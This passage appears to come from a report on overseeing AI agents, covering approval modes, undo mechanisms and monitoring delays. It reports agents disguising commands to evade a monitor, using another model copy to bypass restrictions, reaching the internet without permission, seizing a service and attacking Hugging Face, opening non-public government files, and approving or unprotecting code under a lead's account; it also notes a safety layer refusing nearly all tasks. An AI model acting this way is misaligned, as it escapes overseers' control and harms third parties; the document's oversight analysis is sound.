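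There is no evidence that this happened, and the flagging could equally have biased the result against auto mode. But Anthropic hasn't published how many sessions of each kind there were or how many of them it flagged, so readers can't compare harm per session. The result is consistent with the claim that auto mode is safer than typical clicking, but it is too weak to establish it.

### The wider rollout

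Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026, and later versions extended this to every plan in the terminal and the VS Code editor. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The published safety data covers only Claude Code. The results may not carry over to those apps, because version control can't reverse a mistaken email or calendar invitation.

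Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It had earlier written that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The customers in Vorwerck's article seem to follow the advice. An engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each tool call by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses it for all his coding but reviews comments on other people's work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health configured it not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers, so their examples don't show how common such care is, but all three kept a human decision for actions that are hard to undo.

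### Auditing and overruling the reviewer

An automated reviewer still checks actions before they run, and it takes over only the user's veto. If nobody can find out what the reviewer allowed, the user has lost the veto and cannot see how it is being used. Replacing the user's approval therefore preserves oversight capacity only if the harness logs the reviewer's decisions and people can audit and overrule them.

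Both Claude Code and Codex make denials easy to find. Claude Code lists recently denied actions, and the user can mark one for another try. Codex keeps up to ten recent denials for each conversation, and the user can approve one for a single retry. The reviewer checks that retry too, and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

The reviewer's worst mistakes, however, are among its approvals, so a list of refusals won't show them. If one action in a thousand is bad and the reviewer misses 17 per cent of those, an auditor sampling approvals at random would have to read nearly 6,000 on average to find one mistake. Auditors would do better to select approvals by type, such as every deletion outside the project or every change to shared systems.

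That requires a record with enough detail. Anthropic lets organisations export Claude Code's tool activity to their own monitoring systems, and says the events from Cowork, another of its agent products, can include the classifier's verdict and category. But Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, notes that Claude Code's export is off by default and that it hides prompts and tool arguments unless that setting is changed. If an organisation turns on the export but leaves those details hidden, an auditor might learn that the agent ran a shell command, but not which one.

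Users can also overrule the reviewer in advance. A deny rule blocks an action before it reaches the classifier, and an ask rule requires the user's approval for that action alone. Anthropic points out that these rules match a command as written, so a rule for "git push" misses a push with an extra option between the two words. A user can also tell the agent "don't push", and the classifier should treat this as a limit until the user lifts it. But the limit exists only in the conversation, and it can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long session, such as an overnight job, to save space.

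These controls matter more because auto mode's defaults change. In March, Anthropic listed pushing straight to the main branch among the actions that auto mode blocked. The current rules allow ordinary pushes to the main branch but still block the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved. A team that relies on a colleague to read the overnight update before it reaches the main branch should now enforce that review in the repository itself, because auto mode could otherwise let the agent push the update directly.

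Auto mode's rules against disabling logging and changing permission settings protect oversight directly. The current list also covers writing to Claude Code's session transcripts, approving the agent's own pull request, typing commands into Claude Code's interface, and starting another agent that runs without approval or a sandbox. When an agent hands work to a second agent, the instructions it gives would look like a user's request. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for.

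These rules depend on the same classifier that misreads loose requests. By default, only the rule against sending data out is absolute, and a user's specific request can lift the others. That is reasonable when the user does want to change the settings, but it means that protecting the log depends on a model correctly judging whether the user consented. Within an organisation, a developer's personal exception can also override one of the company's ordinary block rules. For limits that have to hold, Anthropic recommends deny rules in settings that the organisation manages. The log is also safer if the harness sends a copy somewhere the agent has no permission to write.

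## What can be undone after an agent has acted

When a user or an automated reviewer lets a bad action through, the damage depends on how much of it someone can still undo. People can undo most of an agent's changes to files if software saved the earlier versions. Payments are harder to undo, and no one can undo the disclosure of a secret once a stranger has read it.

### A file edit, a refund and a leaked password

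Suppose an agent mistakenly overwrites a paragraph in a private document, charges a customer twice for one order, and posts a password on a public forum.

If an agent changes a document and an earlier version exists, the user can restore it exactly. If an agent charges a customer twice, the company can only compensate for the mistake. A refund returns the money, but the customer went without it for a few days and may have paid an overdraft fee. Leaking a password is irreversible, because the owner can cancel the password but nobody can undo the disclosure.

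Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for restoring something exactly:

1. Someone captured the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. Whoever wants to undo the change already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The private document meets all of these conditions, while the charge and the password fail because they involve outsiders. Logging an action is also not enough to make it reversible. An audit log may contain the old value of a setting even if neither the agent nor the user has permission to restore it.

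Their preprint, dated November 2026, sorts actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have with each:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Act |
| Restorable | Putting back the recorded state | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
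| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Not possible, as with any disclosure to outsiders | Never act alone |

Whether an action can be undone often depends on circumstances that can't be inferred from the command's name. Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it. In their set-ups, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. Closing a tab may therefore be harmless in one case, while in another the agent destroys an hour of someone's writing.

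### Counting tools and counting calls

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. They labelled 333 as read-only. Of the other 203, they classed 115 (57 per cent) as irreversible, 39 as hard to recover, 18 as compensable and only 31 as restorable.

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy estimated that only 0.8 per cent of tool calls were irreversible. This is compatible with the registry figure because the study counted calls, while the registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it. An agent may read files 500 times and send one email, so irreversible tools can make up a fifth of the tools it has available but less than a hundredth of its calls. The registry also labels a tool by its broadest effect, so a general tool for changing a database counts as irreversible even when an agent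 uses it to correct one value that somebody has backed up.

Agents that ask only about irreversible calls would therefore rarely interrupt people, but a short list of dangerous tools won't identify those calls. The list would have to include more than half of the tools that change anything, and most calls to some of those tools may be harmless.

The registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. He agreed with the draft label for 75 of the 148 tools he rated, put 67 in a less reversible class and put 6 in a more reversible one. He disagreed most about the tools that an agent could use without asking. Of the 31 that the registry calls restorable, he agreed about only one. He agreed with the irreversible label for 30 of the 34 tools reviewed. A review by one co-author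 using AI suggestions can't establish which ratings are right, but it suggests that people easily overestimate what they can restore.

Tool publishers also provide hints, such as whether a tool is read-only or may destroy something. They can't use these hints to mark an action as compensable, and the hints differed from the draft labels for 118 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare. Ten tools that publishers had marked read-only were in the registry's irreversible class. A team that skips prompts whenever a publisher declares a tool read-only is relying on claims that may be unchecked.

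### Undo can destroy later work

Even a perfect snapshot can be the wrong thing to restore. In one set of tests, an agent edited a text file, and in some cases a colleague then edited the same file. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of removing the agent's edit:

| | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
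| Colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Repeating each test with four versions of the file gave the same result every time. The files were artificial, and no two edits happened at once, so real projects will be messier. But the main result doesn't need a large sample, because a snapshot can't contain work that people did after it was taken.

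Other tools had the same problem. In one test with Git, a contributor made a commit after the agent's. The documented way to undo the agent's commit instead removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file survived on disk. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check that only compared the two states would not have detected the lost row.

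The longer a team waits to undo an agent's action, the more it often loses by doing so. If an agent's overnight update corrupts a database, restoring the backup an hour later loses an hour of customers' orders, and restoring it after a week loses a week of them. The team may still have the backup long after restoring it would lose too many orders. Someone can pick out the good records by hand, but that takes a lot of time.

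### Why a reversibility rule didn't reduce prompts

Requiring approval only for actions that are hard to reverse would not have reduced requests in a test by Waghmare and Sufi, compared with a simple rule that distinguishes only reading from writing. They used recordings of 1,209 harmless runs from two benchmarks, mostly simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Their rule would have required approval 1,904 times, and the simple rule 1,895 times.

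About 95 per cent of the prompts came from the three customer-service settings, where the two rules led to confirmation prompts equally often. The reversibility rule lets an agent act without asking only if the action has no effect or is restorable, and apparently no change to a booking or an order qualified. The result might be different for coding agents, which spend much of their time working with files.

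The reversibility rule covered more attacks than the simple rule. Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 recorded runs in which an attacker had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. Their rule would have required confirmation of that action in all 29 runs, and the simple rule in 18. Their rule caught the other 11 because it treats a web request as a possible data leak once the agent has read something. This is a sensible precaution, but when they treated web requests as ordinary reading, their rule also caught 18.

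They also simulated saving a copy of a file before the agent added to it, which made the action restorable. Only one action in the harmless runs met the conditions, so this removed a single prompt. Labelling actions by how reversible they are therefore does little by itself to reduce interruptions. It also takes making more of the actions reversible, which is easiest with files.

### Holding file changes until someone reviews them

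Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's file changes until the user accepts them, an approach called *staging*. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store and leaves the original unchanged. The agent sees the new version and continues working as if the original had changed.

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent notices a mistake, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. When the work is finished, the user reviews the overall changes and either commits them to the real disk or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

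Snapshots can't undo the reading of a secret, so by default YoloFS pauses a command that tries to open a file in the user's home directory and asks whether to allow it. The prompt names the file, and the user can save the answer as a rule that applies to any command that tries to open it. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access, so an overnight job doesn't have to wait until morning.

Git can already undo some of an agent's changes, but it covers less than developers may assume. It doesn't track files outside the project or files that the user has told it to ignore, which often contain passwords. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. Among the public damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 40 per cent of those with a known outcome involved at least some permanent loss, including uncommitted work in some cases.

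In a test, Claude Code ran 11 routine-looking jobs, with and without YoloFS, in which a command secretly deleted or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten jobs and asked the user about the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of these eight, a program meant to check code for errors had deleted two files. Claude Code judged this "unusual for a linting tool" and went back to the earlier snapshot.

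In the remaining three jobs, Claude saw the changes but took them for part of the work. In one, an installation script had reset the project's configuration. YoloFS still held the changes back, so a user could have rejected them, but the test included no users and can't show whether anyone would have. Users may well take such changes for normal work too. In the earlier experiments, people who reviewed finished work found only about half of the errors.

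On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS reduced how often Claude Code stopped for the user from an average of 0.9 times per task to 0.4, with a success rate of 99 per cent instead of 98. Changes inside the project needed no approval while the agent worked. This is good evidence that later review can replace many prompts about files. But it comes from the system's own designers, and the 11 projects with hidden damage had only 10 to 41 lines of code. A list of changed files is easy to check in a project that small, but it could run to thousands of entries after a large build.

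### Preparing an undo for other systems

Databases and online services need their own ways to undo changes. *CoAgent* (2026), a proposal for agents that work on the same systems, requires every tool to have one part that saves what an undo will need, another that makes the change, and a third that restores the earlier state. The tool must save first because the change can destroy the information needed to reverse it. If an agent deletes a database, the tool can undo the deletion only if it has already copied the database's structure and contents.

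For work that spans several services, designers often use *compensating transactions*, which pair each step with an action that can offset it later. An agent arranging a trip might book a flight and then cancel it if no hotel is available. This depends on the airline accepting cancellations, and the traveller may still lose a fee. When several agents work at once, one may have already acted on a result that another later tries to cancel. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes rollback as the part of its design furthest from what current production systems can do.

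Users may also mistake resetting the agent for undoing its actions. Software can always remove the latest steps from an agent's context, the text the model works from, but *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the outside world. A user who rewinds the conversation to a point before the agent sent an email may think this also unsends the email. *Task-State Governance* (2026) deals with this by showing the user, before a rollback, which steps the software can reverse and which effects will remain.

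An email or a payment is easiest to stop before it is sent. *Cordon* (2026) holds such outside effects while the agent works and releases them only after checking the whole piece of work against the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy. Once released, they can only be audited and compensated for. *CoAgent* similarly does not send external mail or make payments until the agents ahead in its ordering have committed their work.

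Delayed sending helps only if a person or a reliable check reviews the message before it goes out. A ten-minute delay does little if the user is asleep and nothing else checks the message, and holding an email until the user agrees still requires approval in advance. Delay also doesn't suit jobs where the agent needs a reply before it can continue, such as an answer from a supplier.

### Checking for an undo before acting

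Software can also look for a way to reverse an action before allowing it. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a person lists in advance which tools reverse which others, and how completely. When the agent is about to change something, the system looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the change.

Each undo step gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, compensation scores less, and an irreversible action or an outside side effect scores 0. The score for compensation is the list-writer's confidence in the undo multiplied by one minus the expected loss. If the writer's confidence in cancelling a booking is 0.9 and the fee counts as a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.81. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. The booking would just pass, but adding an outside email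 to the same plan would reduce the score to 0.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The average task score improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. On airline tasks, four of the models' scores rose by between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop, however, one larger model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods there, which a customer may have asked for.

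POLAR's gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo changes. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that could not undo any change on the airline tasks, so it refused nearly everything. It raised the task score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. Perhaps the weaker models did better when they were allowed to do less. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that the task score doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

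Users may want an action that is irreversible, so refusing it outright is often the wrong response, and asking them would make more sense. POLAR has a setting that asks the user, but its records are too incomplete to show how well that setting works.

### When recovery itself goes wrong

Undoing an action takes another action, which can also fail. Suppose an agent refunds a charge, the payment service sends the money, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, the customer may receive two refunds.

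In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope with lost confirmations in simulated business tasks such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer. They ran each task once normally and once with a fault, under otherwise the same conditions. They measured recovery only where the normal run had succeeded, so that an agent's inability to do the task wouldn't count as a failure to recover. They also monitored what happened at the service itself, because an agent can report success after paying twice.

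In 2,880 pairs of runs, agents using two small open models completed 83.5 per cent of the normal runs. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7 per cent of eligible pairs, meaning those in which the normal run had succeeded. Where the software retried after an error, 53.3 per cent of the runs with a fault produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge. Two commercial models completed 79.2 per cent of normal runs but recovered in only 21.5 per cent of eligible pairs with simple retries.

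The timing of the fault made a large difference. Sah and colleagues compared faults at three points in four of the tasks, using the commercial models:

| Share of eligible runs that recovered | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Change made, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Check what happened, then try again | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Retrying an action is safe if the first attempt changed nothing. Retrying fails when the first attempt left a change half finished, and even checking before the retry may not help. In one task, Git had left a lock file behind, and the recovery method had no step for removing it.

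The most effective remedy was to change the services rather than the agents. A request can carry an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeat and ignore it. Sending these keys helped little at first, because only three of the 12 test tasks used services that recognised them. When Sah and colleagues added support to every service, recovery with the commercial models rose from 33.2 to 97.2 per cent, and the duplicates disappeared. For a team choosing which payment service an agent may use, support for these keys probably matters more than which model the agent runs.

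UndoBench doesn't test whether agents can undo their own mistakes. Sah and colleagues left snapshots and compensating actions out of the comparison, and they didn't test faults that occur during compensation, so the case of the double refund remains untested. They used only 12 test tasks, all in simulated services.

There is little research on rollback. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep memories and other information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 exposed any rollback mechanism. Some of the 27 only correct a stored fact. Others compensate for a half-finished task or, more rarely, reverse an effect in the outside world. The survey covers research about memory and lasting state, so it doesn't show how many agent products offer undo.

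Rollback also needs preparation. Suppose an agent stores the wrong bank details for a supplier and uses them for three months. Correcting the details is easy, but finding every payment that relied on them is possible only if the software recorded which information led to which action. Ding and colleagues found that agents rarely keep such records.

### Where undo can't replace approval

Shi and DiFranzo argue that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it needs before it runs. They would judge an undo by its consequences, since cancelling a tool call doesn't remove data that someone has already copied. Approval is far from reliable, but in the earlier cost illustration even an inattentive approver did better than later review when nothing was reversible. Several kinds of action therefore still need a decision in advance, or a fixed limit that prevents them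 altogether:

- Disclosing information, whether by sending a message, publishing a page or uploading a file. If an agent has access to the internet, the decision should come before it reads a secret, because staging its file changes won't stop the secret from leaking.
- Destroying the only copy of something, or the means of recovering it, such as the backups in the overnight job.
- Spending money or making commitments beyond an agreed amount. Compensation costs something, and the other party may refuse it. Below that amount, a budget approved in advance can replace separate prompts.
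- Changing who has access to a system, or taking a service offline. Someone can often reverse the setting, but that may require an administrator who is asleep. It also won't make up for the hours of lost service or remove an intruder who got in meanwhile.
- Changing live data that other people start using at once. A backup may exist for days, but restoring it soon means erasing their work. If the agent can make the change on a separate copy first, a person can review it there and approve only the final step.

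## How quickly monitoring and later review find a problem

Being able to undo an action only helps if someone learns of the mistake in time. Automated monitoring can alert a person to a suspicious action within half an hour. But in July 2026 OpenAI took nine days to find out that its own agents had attacked another company, even though its systems had raised two alerts about agents in its tests before the attack began. Agents also now produce changes faster than anyone reviewing the finished work can read them.

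### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. Another model, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the full record of an agent's work, including what the agent saw, which tools it called, and its *chain of thought* (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). OpenAI said the monitoring covers 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, and that the more serious cases go to a person for review within 30 minutes.

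The monitor looks at what an agent has already done, unlike the automated reviewers in Codex and Claude Code. A half-hour delay is acceptable for most file changes, because the earlier version will still exist, but it is too long if an agent has uploaded a file to the public internet. The monitor caught agents trying to do this. Other agents had disguised their commands to avoid monitoring, or called another copy of the model to get around a restriction. OpenAI said it had found no sabotage and no agents secretly pursuing their own aims.

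The 30 minutes also cover only the time until a person receives the case. That person still has to understand it and decide what to do, and the agent may keep building on its mistake in the meantime.

OpenAI said that less than 0.1 per cent of traffic is not covered by its monitor, mostly from custom or local set-ups. That share is small, but these set-ups may also have fewer of the other safeguards.

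An agent might also try to evade the monitor. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees noticed on their own, and more. This is a weak test of evasion, since employees tend to notice what an agent does openly. An OpenAI researcher has answered that the models' reasoning is currently easy to read, so a plan to evade the monitor should show up there. Later models' reasoning may be harder to read. A monitor could also share the blind spots of the agent it watches, or cooperate with it, if both are versions of the same model. OpenAI therefore runs several monitors over the same work, including older models.

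The most serious gap came from OpenAI's choice of what to monitor. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the July attack that it had concentrated this kind of monitoring on coding by its staff and not on research, such as tests of unreleased models. The agents behind the attack were taking part in those tests, so the 99.9 per cent figure does not apply to them.

### What the logs add to an alert

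An ordinary security log can show that a program started, a file changed or a computer tried to reach a server, but not what the user asked for. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that Codex can also record the user's prompts, each decision to approve or refuse an action, the results of tool calls, and which network requests the proxy allowed or blocked.

If the developer's computer contacted an unfamiliar server at 2 a.m. during the overnight update, the security log would show the connection. Codex's log could show that she had asked for new package versions, which command made the connection, and whether anyone had approved it. A security team could then tell fairly quickly whether the connection was a normal download, a mistake or something worse.

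At OpenAI, when a security tool reports something unusual, an AI agent first reads the Codex logs and gives its analysis to the security team. This shortens the time between an alert and an explanation. The agent doesn't examine actions that never cause an alert, so people would still have to review some of the logs without one. As with Claude Code's export, Codex records the user's prompts only if the company turns that setting on.

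### Two early alerts and a nine-day delay

The July attack was on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of this at about the same time |
| 27 June | Agents caused unusual traffic on OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test and decided that the test could continue |
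| 5 July | An internal service had failed after heavy use by agents | A second alert. Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, and shut it down. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | Agents caused unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI investigated |
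| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies compared records and found that they were probably investigating the same incident |

News coverage broadly agrees with this account. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* confirms that Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack, and that OpenAI named its own models five days later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) dates OpenAI's first contact, in which it asked whether it was a victim, to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI does.

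Once OpenAI looked into the alert of 19 July, it connected its agents with the attack in about a day, partly because the same credentials turned up in both companies' investigations. The records were also good enough for it to later trace the agents' activity back to April. The harness met the first of the four conditions for a remedy by recording what happened, but the second was not met because nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack while it was going on.

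The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack, so a shortage of alerts doesn't explain the delay. The on-call staff knew which test was responsible and said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July others found much stronger evidence, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The alert that finally exposed the agents was about separate activity inside OpenAI, and without it the delay might have been longer.

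OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to research. It claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and improving its monitoring to detect such behaviour. A day's warning would also help little if people responded as they did in June.

The new response rules may therefore matter more than the better monitor. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. If the teams on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work, so a pause should come within about an hour of detection. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rules, they would be expected to pause it unless they could show that the alert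 was false. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

Outside evidence on the delay is limited. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published an analysis of the incident, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier alerts, and of how OpenAI found the connection afterwards, comes mostly from OpenAI.

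A second OpenAI incident seems to have gone unnoticed for longer, though its dates remain unconfirmed. An agent reportedly opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. If these dates are right, at least six weeks passed before OpenAI knew and 12 weeks before the government did. Earlier detection and reporting could not have undone the access, but they could have let the government close the security gap and warn anyone affected sooner.

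### Twice as many changes to review

Most mistakes agents make will never set off a security alert. A wrong calculation or a badly chosen package looks like normal work, so someone has to read the result to find the mistake.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. The median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

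Because the company also had more developers, the total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to deal with. The share that people reviewed fell:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
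| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that people did about as much careful review as before but didn't do more as the number of pull requests grew. They either approved the extra pull requests without comment or didn't review them. The total number of pull requests more than tripled and the share that no person reviewed nearly tripled, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

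The company's usual measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged went from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because reverts should have risen if lighter review had let through a lot of obviously broken code.

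A high merge rate and a low revert rate are weak evidence that the reviews were good. A high merge rate, like a high approval rate for prompts, doesn't show that anyone read the changes. A revert requires someone to notice a fault first, so a low revert rate can mean that there are few faults or that few people are looking. The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that AI use increased the number of reverts per developer 1.4 times, but the number of all pull requests 1.8 times. They point out that these measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain.

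A company that relies on later review would learn more from the time between a merge and its revert than from the revert rate alone. Light review before merging may be tolerable if developers usually find faults within two days and can undo changes for a week. A low revert rate isn't reassuring if they usually take a month to find faults.

Review was slower as well as less thorough. After the company set its goal, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size. The AI-written ones may have been harder in ways that the comparison didn't capture. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so an average company might see a smaller rise in output and less strain on its reviewers.

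Larger collections of pull requests suggest that reviewers elsewhere are also commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The number of human comments per thousand lines of code fell for all types of pull request, including those with no detectable use of AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without detectable AI use, and a smaller share of those with it, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when each contributor was weighted equally, so it seems to come from a minority of very productive contributors. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, 79.0 per cent of merged pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

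### Approvals that nobody can trace to a person

A recorded approval may not show that a person reviewed the work. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined 786 pull requests at Bashi AI, a financial technology startup where he leads a team of three engineers, including himself. From 3 October 2026, a change could be merged into the company's main branch only if it had passed the tests and an account other than the author's had approved it. By 16 October, 263 merges had met this rule, excluding routine bot updates. In 71 of them (27 per cent), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's GitHub account.

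These approvals were part of the normal workflow. An engineer's account opened a pull request. One of Manji's agents reviewed it, confirmed that the tests had passed on that exact version, and approved it under his login. Another agent usually merged it. GitHub then showed a change by an engineer and an approval by the technical lead, as if one person had checked another's work. In 57 of the 71 cases, the change itself carried a marker showing that an agent had helped write it.

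In some of those 71 cases, Manji had decided and the agent passed on his answer, while in others he left the decision to the agent. He kept no record of which was which, so nobody can now separate them. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes were in the live product.

The other 192 merges had an approval from an engineer's account, but agents may have done much of that reviewing too. One engineer described having agents read the changes and draft the review, then checking their findings before posting it. The same engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition". GitHub counts an approval with a condition in its text as an ordinary approval, and both pull requests were merged into the main branch without meeting the precondition.

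A shared login makes later review harder. Reviewers can't pick out the changes that no person examined, and an investigator may spend time asking Manji about a decision he never made. Nobody can withdraw the agent's access without locking Manji out too. The agent also gets all of his permissions. Before 3 October, agents had used his administrator rights to switch off the approval rule around individual merges, and an agent had made every change to the branch's protection that Manji found in the transcripts.

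Logs therefore need to record agents under their own identities. Manji recommends this, along with recording which agent session took each action and who decided on it. An agent that can write this record could name a person who knew nothing about the action, so he would accept a human decision only from an account that no agent can use. Separate accounts aren't enough on GitHub, because permission to open pull requests also lets an agent approve them. The branch's rules must count only approvals from named people. Manji hadn't tested these changes, and his agents were still using his account three days after the study ended.

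Manji's study also shows why logs should be kept long enough for later review. GitHub's record of the 71 approvals looked normal, and Manji could identify the agent behind them only from saved transcripts. Claude Code deletes these after about 30 days, so they would have been gone if an auditor had asked in December. OpenAI needed records from April to reconstruct what its agents had done before July.

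Manji studied his own team and agents at one small company over two weeks, so the 27 per cent figure may not hold elsewhere. But the same confusion can arise wherever agents act through people's accounts, and an outsider looking at the platform's record wouldn't see it.

Playtech's Romanian news report *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului* describes a broader argument for identifying agents in logs, made by Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security. Because of approval fatigue, Brandwine would keep human approval for the moments that require it and otherwise rely on narrow permissions, automatic rules and "accountability end to end".

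He means that a company should be able to trace any result back through the agent to a person. The record should show who started the agent, whom it worked for, what it was allowed to do, and which decision led to the result. If an agent changes a database for an employee, the log should name both the agent and the employee, not just the employee.

Brandwine's proposal would have shown which of Bashi AI's approvals came from agents, but not whether Manji had read the changes, because an agent can act on someone's behalf without that person making the decision. Accountability also doesn't make anyone look sooner. OpenAI could trace its agents once it started looking, but by then the attack had been over for a week. The proposal is a good basis for audit, but it can replace approval only if someone is also responsible for checking the record in time.

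### What later review needs

That job should belong to a named person. At OpenAI, several teams saw parts of the problem before July, but none stopped it. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams respond to such incidents and who can decide to pause the work. For the overnight update, the developer would name a colleague to check the result in the morning and a backup in case that colleague is ill. An AI agent can sort the records first, as OpenAI's does, but a person has to be responsible for acting on what it finds.

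The reviewer also needs a deadline that leaves enough time to understand and repair a problem while it can still be undone. Suppose a team keeps backups for seven days and reviews its agents' work every Monday. If an agent damages a database just after one review, the last good backup will expire around the time of the next one. A daily review would leave almost six days for the repair. The best deadline is often even earlier, because restoring a backup erases whatever people have added since it was made.

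Nobody can read everything by that deadline, so the reviewer has to choose what to check. Random samples are good at finding mistakes that an agent repeats. If an agent makes the same error in 40 package updates and a reviewer checks a random 5 per cent of all updates, the reviewer has about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of seeing at least one of the errors. If the agent makes the error only once, the chance is 5 per cent. For rare but serious mistakes, the reviewer should start with the riskiest types of action, as when auditing an automated reviewer's approvals. The reviewer should still check a small random sample, which can reveal dangers missed when ranking actions by risk.

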